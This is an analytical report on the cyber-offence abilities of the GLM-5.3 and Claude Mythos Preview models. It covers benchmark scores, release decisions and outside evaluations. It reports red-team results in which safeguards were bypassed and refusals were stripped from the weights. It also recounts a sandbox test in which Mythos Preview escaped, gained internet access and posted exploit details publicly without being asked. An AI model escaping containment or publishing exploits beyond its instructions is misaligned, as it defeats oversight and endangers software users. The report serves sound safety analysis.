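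The surprise was therefore the pace of improvement. Z.ai next mentions that the model planned whole exploit chains, but does not say whether anyone at the company had predicted this. It also gives no example of such a plan, and does not say how often the model formed one or when in training the first appeared.

The documentation does not specify what kind of proof the checkers in the security environments accepted. "Vulnerability discovery" could mean that the model had to name the faulty code, make the program crash, or prove that the flaw gave an attacker some control. If Z.ai rewarded only the first or second of these, the model must have learned the later stages elsewhere, most likely from the long coding tasks. If some environments rewarded control, Z.ai was already training the model in the early part of exploitation, and its progress in the later stages would be much easier to explain.

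GLM-5.3 thus falls between a general coding model and a security product. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* contrasts it with Tulongfeng, a vulnerability-finding system that the Chinese security company 360 built from AI models, security data and automated tools. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for part of this work but did not build it solely for that purpose.

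*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic confirming that the model can build complete exploits on its own. How it gained this ability remains an open question.

### The scores

Z.ai compared the two GLM models with the strongest closed models on three tests. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether it can build an exploit from one.

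| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

The documentation attributes the third set of scores to Mythos 5, but the model card lists the same numbers under "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". According to The Standard, Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 is more likely to have scored this high on exploit building, given that OpenAI's filters had reduced GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score to zero.

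GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little because it led Mythos 5 by only about 11 of 1,507 tasks in a single run, a gap that chance could easily produce. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was also close behind at 83.3%. GLM-5.3 solved about 110 more tasks than GLM-5.2, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

The models differ far more on the exploit-building tests. Kimi K3, which scored 80.0% on CyberGym, completed 36 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 70 in six. GLM-5.3 completed many more than Kimi K3, but fewer in six hours than the closed models Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed in two. Extending the time from two hours to six raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and each closed model's total by 36%.

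Z.ai concludes from these results that GLM-5.3 generally improved most over GLM-5.2 at the late stages of exploitation, where the gap to the closed models is also widest. Whether the improvement was largest there depends partly on how it is measured. GLM-5.2 already succeeded on 77.2% of CyberGym, so no successor could have doubled its score, but GLM-5.3 reduced failures by about a third. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 3.6 times as many tasks in two hours as GLM-5.2, but reduced failures by only about 9%, if both models attempted the same 869 tasks.

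The odds of success (successes divided by failures) give a fairer comparison because they are less distorted when a score is near the top or bottom of its scale. The odds rose from 3.4 to 5.5 on CyberGym, a factor of 1.6, and from 0.035 to 0.137 on ExploitGym, a factor of about 4. Z.ai's pattern still holds on this measure, but the difference between the two benchmarks is smaller than the raw multiples suggest.

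GLM-5.3 also made large gains outside security. Its score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. On Z.ai's own coding test, its score rose from 23.4% to 34.5%, while the number of tokens it wrote per task fell from about 96,000 to 75,000. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also found an improvement, rating GLM-5.3 at 1,769 on GDPval-AA and GLM-5.2 at 1,508.

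A model that had become much better at long technical work in general should gain most on the security tests that require the most of it. The scores fit this explanation well, but they would also fit a model that had practised a large number of security tasks, so they aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

### Flaws in real software

Z.ai also applied its models to existing software. Since GLM-5.2, several Chinese security teams have run the models on real projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network software. After experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects remained.

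The documentation describes 1,097 of these as "medium-to-high severity". Z.ai's public disclosure ledger, *披露账本*, lists 107 critical and 990 high-severity flaws, which also total 1,097, along with 1,286 medium and 53 low. If the ledger's ratings are correct, about 45% of the findings are high or critical, and the documentation understates their severity.

Outsiders can examine only a small part of the findings. When the ledger's total was 2,436, the figure in the launch announcement, it marked 53 flaws as public, or about 2%. (These are not the 53 low-severity flaws, since several are rated high.) The public entries include flaws in Linux, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser, so at least some of the findings concern important software. Withholding the rest is normal practice, because details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers.

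Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects to the projects' maintainers by 2 November 2026, and knew of repairs for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). Z.ai's figure of 53 instead counts flaws that have been made public. The overview of Z.ai's ledger gives no separate count of flaws that maintainers know about or have repaired, so comparing 53 with 5,087 would be unfair to Z.ai.

The total is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular. The teams had been using Z.ai's models since GLM-5.2, and the company does not divide the findings by model. One public entry, the FreeBSD flaw, has a number from a Chinese vulnerability database that appears to date from May 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The total also counts flaws, and finding a flaw does not require an exploit chain. It supports Z.ai's claim that its models can find flaws, which the company deliberately trained them to do, but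 it is little evidence about exploit chaining, which came as a surprise.

### What a before-and-after comparison can establish

Z.ai built both models on the same base model, so this comparison separates the effects of post-training from those of a larger network or more pre-training. Most comparisons between two generations of a model mix these effects.

Z.ai may not have tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the same way. The model card's notes on the three cyber tests specify the software and settings for GLM-5.3 but do not mention GLM-5.2. For the ExploitGym time limits, the card gives speeds only for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max. A different setup for GLM-5.2 could explain some of the difference, but hardly the whole rise from 29 tasks to 105.

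GLM-5.2's score may also have understated its ability. Two other open-weight models scored far higher on ExploitBench when researchers stopped them from giving up early. Tripling GLM-5.2's time on ExploitGym let it solve only ten more tasks, so lack of time was not its main problem, but giving up on difficult tasks could have been. Z.ai had been working on this weakness since GLM-5.1, which it built to stay productive over hundreds of rounds of work. Greater persistence may therefore explain part of GLM-5.3's gain.

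To find out whether the skill transferred from general coding, Z.ai would have to test the coding and security training separately, for example by training one copy of the model on the new coding environments without the security tasks and another on the security tasks alone. If the first copy reached about 50% on ExploitBench, most of the gain would have come from coding. If it stayed near GLM-5.2's 24% and the second copy did well, most of the gain would have come from the security tasks. If both copies did poorly, that would suggest that a model needs the two kinds of training together.

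Z.ai's documentation and model card describe no such experiment. The card refers readers to the technical report on GLM-5, which appeared in February, six months before GLM-5.3. Transfer therefore remains a good hypothesis that has not been directly tested.

Only Z.ai's own statement supports the claim that the capability was unplanned. Neither document states a forecast, so the size of the surprise is unknown. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% on ExploitBench would give someone who expected 30% much more reason to reconsider their forecasting methods than someone who expected 50%.

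Z.ai had commercial reasons to give this account, since it was presenting the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. But it also delayed releasing the weights of a model it wanted people to adopt, which gives its account some credibility.

Even if Z.ai was sincerely surprised, Anthropic was not the only developer expected to reach this ability. It had announced Mythos Preview in April and, according to Fasano and colleagues, already expected the same ability to spread to many other models. Z.ai's models had also been improving quickly. GLM-5.1 completed 4 or 11 tasks in the original ExploitGym tests, depending on whether exploits of other flaws count, and GLM-5.2 completed 29 in Z.ai's tests. That is an increase of between about 2.6 and 7 times, compared with 3.6 times from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no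 sign that growth suddenly accelerated with GLM-5.3.

Comparing two finished models can't show whether the skill appeared abruptly during training. An outside comparison doesn't help much either. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in four of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 in none. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time.

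Checkpoint scores from the month of training, broken down by ExploitBench's 16 flags, would be better evidence, but Z.ai's documentation and model card contain none. A gradual rise in the early flags, followed by the harder ones, would suggest steady learning. If many of the harder flags first appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, that would greatly strengthen the case for an abrupt change.

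## GLM-5.3: the two-week delay of the weights and the tests that followed

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it made the model available to customers immediately and withheld only the weights. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding subscription, its programming tool ZCode, and its API, which lets other programs send requests to a model on the company's machines. In its launch post, Z.ai promised the weights "soon in two weeks", or about 28 August. The company seems to have kept to that schedule, since The Straits Times later reported that the release came after a two-week delay for additional safety testing.

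In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen cite a Z.ai post saying that a select group of launch partners would get access first and others later. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article DeepLearning.AI published before the weights came out, lists ordinary subscriptions from $18 a month. The partners may have received functions that other customers did not, though Z.ai's wording leaves this unclear.

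### What Z.ai did with the time

Z.ai said it would complete its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards before publishing the weights. According to DeepLearning.AI, vetted security partners would take part in the evaluation. Baptista and Chen report that the company had already added software to screen risky requests and a system to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also promised a trusted-access programme that would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai wanted these measures to stop harmful activity without blocking people who fix bugs, teach security or test systems with permission.

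Refusal training was the only announced safeguard that could still work after the weights were released, because it changes the weights. Screening, monitoring and identity checks do not apply to downloaded copies, so Z.ai could reserve functions for verified users on its platform but could not withhold the same skills from people who had downloaded the weights.

Z.ai has published little about what the evaluation found. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists benchmark scores and test settings in detail, but gives no refusal rates, no findings from partners and no comparison of the safeguards before and after the two-week delay. Neither the card nor Baptista and Chen's account of the announcement names a capability threshold or says who decided that the weights were safe to publish.

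It is hard to know what the delay was for, because Z.ai did not say beforehand which results would keep the weights back for longer. It announced the length of the delay before the assessments were complete. If it had set a threshold, outsiders could treat the release as evidence that the model had passed. Without one, a release on schedule could mean that the evaluation went well, or just that the date was fixed and the results could not change it.

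The partners are also hard to identify. Z.ai's public ledger of software flaws names its contributors. As of 18 August, the security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of the 2,436 findings, or 56%, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted 325 and 212, and the security company nsfocus 205. These teams are natural candidates to evaluate the model, but searching for flaws in other people's software is a different job from checking whether a model will help an attacker.

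Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay open weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open models. But on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's launch page and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

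The delay also disadvantaged some defenders. Noze points out that a company that could not let its code leave its own network could not use GLM-5.3 on that code until the weights were out. Z.ai had presented the model as a tool for such defenders, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should not depend on a few closed providers. At the launch, it also announced an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model.

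### The licence and GLM-5.3-Flash

The licence for the full GLM-5.3 is unconfirmed. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had not yet announced one, and the text of the model card contains no licence terms. An MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work as long as they keep the copyright notice, would fit Z.ai's past practice. GLM-5.2 has one, and so does GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters.

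The licence matters mainly to companies that want to build products on GLM-5.3. Copyright law is unlikely to deter someone who plans to break into a computer system.

GLM-5.3-Flash is more important for judging the delay. It had become popular under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Z.ai then released its weights, apparently while still holding back those of the larger model. The DeepLearning.AI article mentions no safety delay for Flash.

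Flash showed some of the skill that had worried Z.ai. Researchers at Anthropic gave it public information about two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model work and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Flash did not have to find the flaws itself, but attackers often start from published flaws too.

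Z.ai has said less about any evaluation of Flash than about the one for GLM-5.3. If it did not evaluate Flash in the same way, it was taking precautions with the stronger model while a weaker but still useful one was already available. Flash's release is the closest comparison for how Z.ai handles such models, and it suggests that the company had not adopted a delay as a rule for every capable model.

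### CAISI's four-month estimate

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were due. According to Kumari, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and estimated that the model was about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI based this estimate on a combined score from its own set of cyber benchmarks.

The comparison included American models that are available only to vetted users. The four-month gap is therefore between a model that anyone can download and the best American model that CAISI could test. The gap with the best American model available to the public could be shorter.

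GLM-5.3 was the third model in one summer to lead the open-weight field in cyber skills. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it. By September, GLM-5.3 had overtaken both.

The lag had hardly changed. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also four months older. Britain's AISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, but only with Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its other tests, which makes the gap four to seven months. These estimates use different methods, so small changes in the lag could easily go unnoticed. GLM-5.3's cyber skill grew faster than Z.ai had expected, but American developers' models were also improving quickly, and the estimates give no sign that GLM-5.3 gained much ground on them.

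How much a four-month lag matters depends on how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading models can.

### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April because that model was skilled at building exploits.

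On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). The benchmark has 41 bugs, so each model presumably made ten attempts at each. A gap of six successes is too small to rank the models. If they were equally good and each attempt were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. The result would also be unsurprising if Mythos Preview's true success rate were about 1.5 times GLM-5.3's.

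Anthropic's internal test has 100 tasks in which the model has to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, which again is too close to rank them. Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero. Four successes are few, but if GLM-5.3 and the four models that scored zero were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance of one model getting all four. GLM-5.3 is probably better than those four models at this stage of exploitation.

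An older result makes it less likely that GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. In two hours, Mythos Preview solved about 17% of the tasks in the original ExploitGym tests, while GLM-5.3 solved about 12% in Z.ai's tests. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different software and measured time differently, but GLM-5.3 may be closest to Mythos Preview on V8, the only program that ExploitBench covers.

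The researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 on real software in isolated environments. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. It worked over a day with less than an hour of human attention. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for networked devices. They reported the browser flaws to the maintainer and were reviewing the others for disclosure.

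The browser session supports the claim that GLM-5.3 can plan and complete exploit chains more strongly than any benchmark score does, because the model had to find the flaws itself and work out how they fitted together. But this was one success with experts using the model, so it gives little idea of how often GLM-5.3 would succeed for someone less skilled.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing and pressing for regulation when it published these results. A report on a dangerous open rival could help with both. But Anthropic also reported that a cheap, downloadable model came close to one it had considered too risky to release widely, which does little to promote Anthropic's own models. More importantly, CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3's capabilities 12 days earlier using its own tests, and Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's. CAISI may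 have preferences of its own, since it belongs to a government that competes with China, but it did not rely on Anthropic's measurements.

### Why 54.4% and 12% can both be right

Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, an average that includes partial credit. Anthropic ran the same benchmark but counted only attempts that ended in a complete exploit, and its figure for the model was less than a quarter of Z.ai's.

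Kimi K3 is the clearest example. It scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI and AISI tested it together in July, although, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, it did not run code of its choice on any of the 41 bugs. A model that earned only the five flags for reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug, on every bug, would score 5/16, or about 31%. Z.ai's own test gave Kimi K3 nearly the same score, 32.2%, which is some evidence that Z.ai ran the benchmark fairly, at least for that model.

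The same arithmetic can reconcile GLM-5.3's two scores. In the three tries per bug that Z.ai's score allows, a model that completes 12% of its attempts will exploit at most about 13 of the 41 bugs. Suppose GLM-5.3 did exploit 13 and only triggered the other 28. Its score would then be

(13 × 16 + 28 × 5) / (41 × 16) ≈ 53%

which is very close to Z.ai's figure.

GLM-5.3 could also have reached 54.4% while exploiting only five easy bugs. If all 50 of its successes in Anthropic's test came from those five, it would have needed nearly eight flags on each of the rest. That would mean it often gained some control inside the browser's sandbox and then got stuck. A count of the distinct bugs that GLM-5.3 exploited would help show which explanation is closer to the truth. The difference matters to defenders because a model that gets stuck on 36 bugs may need only a small improvement to exploit many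 of them.

The name Mythos is a second source of confusion. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, while Anthropic compared it with the older Mythos Preview, from April. GLM-5.3 can be close to Mythos Preview and well behind Mythos 5, which is roughly what one would expect from a four-month lag.

### Irregular's simulated networks

None of the three cyber tests in Z.ai's model card measures whether GLM-5.3 can move through a network towards a goal. Irregular tested this on Z.ai's officially released version of the model, using CyScenarioBench, its set of multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none of them.

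In the three scenarios it completed, GLM-5.3 started from a foothold in one application, reached services inside the simulated network, coordinated its work across several machines and repaired its scripts when they failed. Each success required it to carry a plan through to the target data, so these results are independent evidence that its skill at long tasks extends beyond building exploits.

The best closed models did far better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the exact gap means little, but they would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain all of it. GPT-6 Astra is also several months newer than Mythos Preview, so Irregular's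 test compared GLM-5.3 with a later American frontier model than Anthropic's did.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that Irregular's researchers had deliberately put into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which can make the changes easier to notice. In some runs, the remembered code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Using remembered code broke no rules in this test, but it did in a separate test where the researchers had forbidden it.

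Z.ai's precautions in its CyberGym runs could not stop GLM-5.3 from remembering code, so its score of 84.5% may partly reflect familiarity with well-known projects. Irregular has seen the same recall of code in closed models, so the ranking may be more reliable than the scores. Remembering code helps less with flaws that nobody had found before, such as those in Anthropic's browser session.

### How the safeguards held up

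Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. With access to the weights, they could also remove nearly all of the model's refusals without much loss of general ability. Several developers published modified versions of the model within days of its release. Refusal training was the only announced safeguard released with the weights, so little of Z.ai's preparation still applied to users of those versions.

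The training did have some effect on unmodified copies of GLM-5.3, which refused more than 90% of the prompts in two benchmarks of harmful requests. Tom's Hardware describes the model's refusal rate as on par with that of Anthropic's models. But Irregular saw no refusals in 13 offensive scenarios. A model can refuse openly harmful requests and still accept long technical tasks in a simulated network, where the work looks much like legitimate security testing. Z.ai had said it wanted to permit authorised testing, so it may have allowed some of this deliberately.

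GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern. CAISI's July assessment found that it was potentially harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. Z.ai therefore had a public warning about both problems more than a month before it announced GLM-5.3.

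Anthropic says that the same approaches failed against its own safeguarded Claude models. That comparison deserves more caution than the capability results, because Anthropic both built the Claude safeguards and chose the tests. The comparison also partly reflects release policies, since outsiders don't have Claude's weights and so can't modify them. If they had the weights, Claude's refusals might be just as easy to remove.

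Tom's Hardware doubts that the findings on safeguards are very surprising, since people routinely publish open-weight models with the refusals removed, often for security testing. It adds that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. This would rule out an ordinary laptop, but it is less of an obstacle for a well-funded group that can rent machines. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page lists 37 quantized versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, and shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. The number of people running the model is certainly much smaller, because one user can account for many downloads, but Z.ai could not recall the copies if it changed its mind.

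Z.ai did not immediately respond when The Straits Times asked about Irregular's findings. The assessments by CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all appeared after the model was available to download. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. An outside test before release would fill the largest gap in Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3, provided that someone had decided beforehand what result would stop the release.

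## Claude Mythos Preview: exploit building and a restricted release

Anthropic had faced a similar decision four months before Z.ai. It let outside testers examine an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, announced the model on 7 April 2026, and declined to offer it to the general public. It also explained the model's hacking skill differently from how Z.ai later explained GLM-5.3's.

### Anthropic's account of the origin

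In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote on launch day that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attributed the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them. On its product page, Anthropic likewise calls the model's strength in security "a direct result" of its broader coding ability.

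Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, whereas Anthropic says its model's skill transferred from other training, without the company aiming for it. If that is right, a developer that keeps making its models better at programming may end up with a model capable of cyberattacks, even if it doesn't train for them.

The word "explicitly" matters because a model can also learn a good deal about security indirectly, from pre-training text or from coding tasks that happen to involve fixing dangerous bugs. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's system card, the document on testing and safety that accompanied the launch, describes the training data only in broad terms: public web pages, public and private datasets, and data generated by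 other models.

The card contains some evidence of a general jump in ability. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index of ability. In the lead-up to Mythos Preview, this index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the timeline. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from earlier AI models. It did not publish the details but gave outside reviewers more information.

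A broad advance of this kind fits the transfer account. But the public can't tell whether it came from a better training method, a bigger model or something else, and Anthropic presents Mythos Preview as a new model, not a retrained Opus 4.6. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, whereas comparing GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 does.

It is also unclear how surprised Anthropic was. Early signs in training had pointed to a very strong model, and for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February, and Anthropic says that testing then revealed "a striking leap" in cyber skill. Carlini and colleagues write that the abilities emerged very quickly, but that doesn't show that Anthropic had expected slower progress.

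Anthropic is more open about its surprise at how early versions behaved. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of an isolated computer and send a message to a researcher. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic concedes that, when it first gave staff the model, it did not know how risky such behaviour could be. Its automated checks could not easily simulate long sessions on networked computers, where the problems occurred.

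### What the 181 Firefox exploits were

According to the launch post, Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

According to Anthropic's system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and made five attempts from each group, or 250 in all. To succeed, it had to copy a secret to another directory, which JavaScript in a browser should not be able to do. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox and several other protections, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox. The test therefore measured the model's ability to build one part of a browser attack from flaws that another model had found.

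The 181 successes are 72.4% of the attempts. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the card, gives success rates of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6, but the 84% includes the 29 attempts that ended in partial control. Opus 4.6's 15.2% would be 38 attempts, most of which probably ended in partial control too, given how rarely it had completed an exploit before. Mythos Preview did about five and a half times as well as its predecessor if partial control counts as success, and roughly a hundred times as well if only complete exploits count, which is the comparison that matters to someone whose browser is under attack.

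Almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes depended on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes it started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, the model still did better than the older models. Overall, it used four distinct bugs to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, and unreliably.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, explored other bugs and had more success when the two best bugs were missing. After reading a few of its attempts, Anthropic suspected that it had wasted effort on those two because it could recognise them as promising but could not exploit them. Choosing a good target and finishing the exploit seem to be separate skills, and Mythos Preview had both.

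### Finding more and exploiting far more

Anthropic also runs a broader internal test on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the software. Anthropic grades the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, one in the third and none in the top two. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the two lowest tiers, a handful in the third and fourth, and ten in the fifth.

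Mythos Preview found a little over twice as many crashes, but full takeovers rose from zero to ten. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low rate, but an attacker needs only one, and all ten were on fully patched software.

The same pattern appears on public benchmarks. On CyberGym, where a model reproduces a known flaw, Anthropic reports 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6, an increase in the odds of success by a factor of about 2.4. On ExploitGym, where a model must build an exploit, the two models completed 157 and 15 of 898 tasks, and the odds rose by a factor of about 12. The corresponding factors for GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 were 1.6 and 4. Both developers' models improved more at building exploits than at reproducing flaws, although only Z.ai reported adding security tasks. That makes it more plausible that general skill accounts for much of the improvement at the later stages, but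 Anthropic's description of its training is not detailed enough to rule out that security-related tasks also helped there.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, also tested Claude models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited all 12 in real life, but the models were unlikely to be relying on memory because the reports appeared after their training data ended. In a simulation with eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every one. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the runner-up.

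Cheng and colleagues also quote Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's two creators, who was impressed by one of Mythos Preview's exploits. Lee and another specialist had once considered the same plan but dropped it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out without any public description of the technique to copy.

### Unknown flaws and how Anthropic checked them

Benchmarks had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic also had it search real software. The researchers ran many isolated copies, started them on the parts of a program most likely to contain serious bugs, and used another copy to discard trivial reports. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and every major browser. Engineers without formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

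The best-known examples vary considerably in severity. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone crash a machine remotely. About 1,000 runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced this flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Years of automated testing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The researchers did not consider this flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

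The model built complete exploit chains elsewhere. One browser exploit combined four flaws. The model also took under a day, and less than $2,000, to build a Linux kernel chain that turns an ordinary user into an administrator. It also failed at times. It found a serious flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit.

Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of high-severity and critical flaws. It could describe very few of them, because maintainers had fully repaired less than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, and came within one level in 98%. From these results, Carlini and colleagues estimated that there were more than a thousand further critical flaws, but noted that this assumes the remaining reports are equally reliable.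 That assumption is weak, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, and later reports may be less reliable.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of the undisclosed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but Anthropic can use it later to show that it had the document when it published the hash. The hash does not prove that the document describes a real flaw, and the researchers acknowledge that the file could be empty. They promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, readers had to take most of the total on trust. By November, Anthropic had disclosed more than 5,000 flaws to maintainers, who can check them, so the original claim of thousands looks credible.

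### What AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AISI, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level security exercises. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

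Mythos Preview's results varied widely between attempts. The three complete attempts account for 96 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the attempts in which it got past the hard later stages. Results were still improving at AISI's token limit, so a higher limit might have turned some of the seven failures into successes.

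In April the model did not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. AISI cautions that this is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment. The newer version that AISI tested in May finished Cooling Tower and completed The Last Ones six times, up from three. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* points out that a model can improve between releases under the same name. A company that approves a model once and keeps training it may soon be offering a version that was never tested.

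AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic includes in the system card, had an early version of the model try to escape from a properly configured, up-to-date isolated environment, and it found no new way out.

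### The decision to restrict it

Anthropic launched the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Cheng and colleagues later explained that they were less worried about its ability to find complex flaws than about its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join these into a complete chain.

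Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for at least 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD search. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, and promised to report its findings publicly within 90 days.

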